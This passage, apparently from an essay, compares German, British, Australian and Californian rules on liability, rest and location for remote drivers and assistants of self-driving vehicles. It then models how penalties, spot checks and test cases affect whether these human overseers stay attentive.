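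The ordinance treats a remote driver as the vehicle's driver for as long as they steer it or are supposed to. Under general German traffic law, a driver has to pay for damage unless they can show that they were not at fault, and the keeper is liable even without fault. Bird & Bird notes that some of a driver's other duties make little sense for a remote driver, who cannot put out a warning triangle after a breakdown or wait at the scene of an accident.

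Under Germany's 2021 law on self-driving cars, a technical supervisor authorises manoeuvres in exceptional cases, whereas a remote driver continuously performs the whole driving task, according to the law firm Noerr. The supervisor can also switch the automation off. The law gives supervisors a defined duty but does not make them the driver, so they can be at fault for approving a bad manoeuvre without being responsible for everything the car does. This avoids much of Koopman's problem.

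The ordinance could also produce useful evidence. Keepers must commission independent research on road safety and on how the work affects remote drivers, with a final report 36 months after the vehicle's registration. State authorities can require a safety driver on board for a limited period. Researchers could compare the same vehicle on the same streets before and after that period, although the remote driver would have gained experience by then. But Taylor Wessing (2026) describes the whole German framework as still changing.

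### British advice on remote driving

The Law Commission, which advises the British government on legal reform, asked for views on remote driving in 2022 and received 41 responses. Its paper *Remote driving* (2023) reports that several respondents made the shared-fate argument, that ordinary drivers pay closer attention because they could be hurt. This shows that the idea influences discussions of the law, but the respondents' opinions are not evidence that it is true.

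Respondents broadly agreed that companies should need a licence for remote driving and that nobody should drive British vehicles from abroad, at least at first. A licensed company would have to submit a safety case, and most of them thought that hiding or misrepresenting safety information in it should be a crime. They also warned that victims could struggle to get compensation. If a connection fails, control may pass back and forth between the remote driver and the software, and the network provider does not guarantee its service.

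The Commission advised the government to ban driving from abroad until international agreements support it. Under its recommendations, remote drivers would be responsible for their own bad driving but not for problems beyond their control, such as a lost connection. Victims would be compensated without having to prove who was at fault. Remote drivers would therefore still have the individual duty that deters neglect, but they would not bear the part of the blame that Elish would call unfair.

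The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with vehicles that drive themselves. It makes a company answerable for how an authorised vehicle drives and requires a licensed operator for journeys with nobody in charge on board. A person in charge in the vehicle is generally not criminally liable for how it drives itself, but must take over when it properly signals them to do so. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so its protections did not yet apply to safety drivers in ordinary trials.

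### Australia's proposals and California's rules

The National Transport Commission's 2024 proposals would make the company behind the automated system responsible for the safety of remote operation, even if it hires a contractor. Remote drivers and assistants would have a smaller duty to take care for themselves and others and to follow the company's reasonable directions. They would also have to work in Australia, partly to limit latency and partly because many of the authorities' powers don't apply overseas.

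The proposals would require companies to report breaches of traffic law and safety incidents involving remote operation. If the regulator published these reports alongside the number of requests the assistants answered, outsiders could begin to estimate how often assistants make mistakes.

California has long required safety drivers to sit in the driver's seat, stay ready to take control and complete the company's training. Its vehicle code defines the operator of an automated vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. A remote assistant who answers a question during a trip does not clearly fit either description.

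Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law. If an assistant mistakenly sends a car through a red light, the notice goes to the company, which can retrain the assistant or improve the screen. California does not appear to have stopped Waymo from basing about half of its assistants in the Philippines. The German rule prevents this for remote drivers, and the Australian proposal would prevent it for both remote drivers and assistants.

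Rules on rest often come from employment law. Remote drivers in Germany must be employees, so they are normally entitled to 11 hours off between working days. California generally requires meal breaks and ten minutes of paid rest for every four hours of work. These rules protect people who work in the state, so they would cover a safety driver in San Francisco but usually not a remote assistant in Arizona who works with the same car. In Britain, respondents to the Law Commission asked it to pay particular attention to remote drivers' hours. The Australian proposals would make companies ensure that remote staff are not impaired by fatigue.

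### Can penalties take the place of danger?

In the simple model of attention, a remote overseer who faces a large enough penalty for a crash has as much reason to watch as someone who could be hurt. In practice, the penalty is less certain than an injury and comes later, because someone must first identify the overseer, find evidence and decide to bring charges. In Tempe, it took more than five years to reach a sentence. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment, so a long prison sentence that almost nobody receives gives an overseer much less reason to watch than physical danger does.

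Penalties have one important advantage, because an employer can apply them before anything goes wrong. Suppose managers also check whether overseers are watching. A remote overseer then has reason to pay attention if

cost of paying attention < p × L + c × F

As before, p is the believed chance of a crash and L is the penalty for one. The chance of being caught not watching is c, and the penalty for that is F. In the earlier invented example, the burden of watching counts as 20, L is 50,000, and p is 1 in 10,000. The expected penalty for a crash is only 5, which is less than 20, so the overseer does not watch. If there is also a 1 in 40 chance (c) of a reprimand that counts as 1,000 (F), the total expected penalty rises to 30 and the overseer watches.

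The reprimand alone is worth 25, so it would still give overseers enough reason to watch if the software became so good that crashes seemed impossible. Physical danger would not, because it gives them less reason to watch as the software improves. Penalties can also protect people outside the car. An employer can punish an overseer as severely for failing to notice a pedestrian as for failing to notice a lorry, although only the lorry threatens an overseer on board.

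Checking the right thing is difficult, though, because a gaze camera cannot measure whether people understand what they see. Airports address a similar problem by occasionally inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine. A robotaxi company could mix past requests with known answers into an assistant's work to see whether the assistant gets them right. This would test judgement as well as attention, and would make mistakes less rare. The tests should run only in spare time, because a real car might be waiting.

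Frequent checks may also stress overseers or encourage them to do whatever scores well. Overseers will intervene too often if the company counts only missed faults, and approve too quickly if it counts only delays. The score would have to include both, weighted by the harm each does.

### Overseers beyond the reach of the courts

When an overseer works abroad, some of these penalties weaken. Suppose the 50,000 for a crash consists of 20,000 for prosecution or a lawsuit, 20,000 for losing the job and 10,000 for guilt. If local courts cannot reach the overseer, the total falls to 30,000. If nobody checks whether the overseer is paying attention, the overseer will then watch only if the chance of a crash seems higher than 1 in 1,500 per shift, instead of 1 in 2,500. The effect would be smaller for most remote assistants, since they already face little risk of prosecution at home.

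Overseers who work from another country still have reason to be careful, because their employer can dismiss them, and losing a well-paid job may hurt more where such jobs are scarce. But investigating them is harder, because the authorities may need a foreign government's help to question them or seize records. A country could reduce this problem by requiring companies to record every remote session and store the recordings within its borders.

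Compensation for victims depends more on the company's location than on the overseer's. A pedestrian injured by a Waymo in California can sue Waymo there, wherever its remote assistant was sitting, and the assistant could rarely afford to pay for a serious injury. The greater danger is that the company and its contractor blame each other, or that both blame the software. A law could prevent this by making the company that runs the service liable for its remote staff's mistakes as if they were its own employees, whatever their job title and wherever they work. The company would then also have a financial reason to check how well they work.
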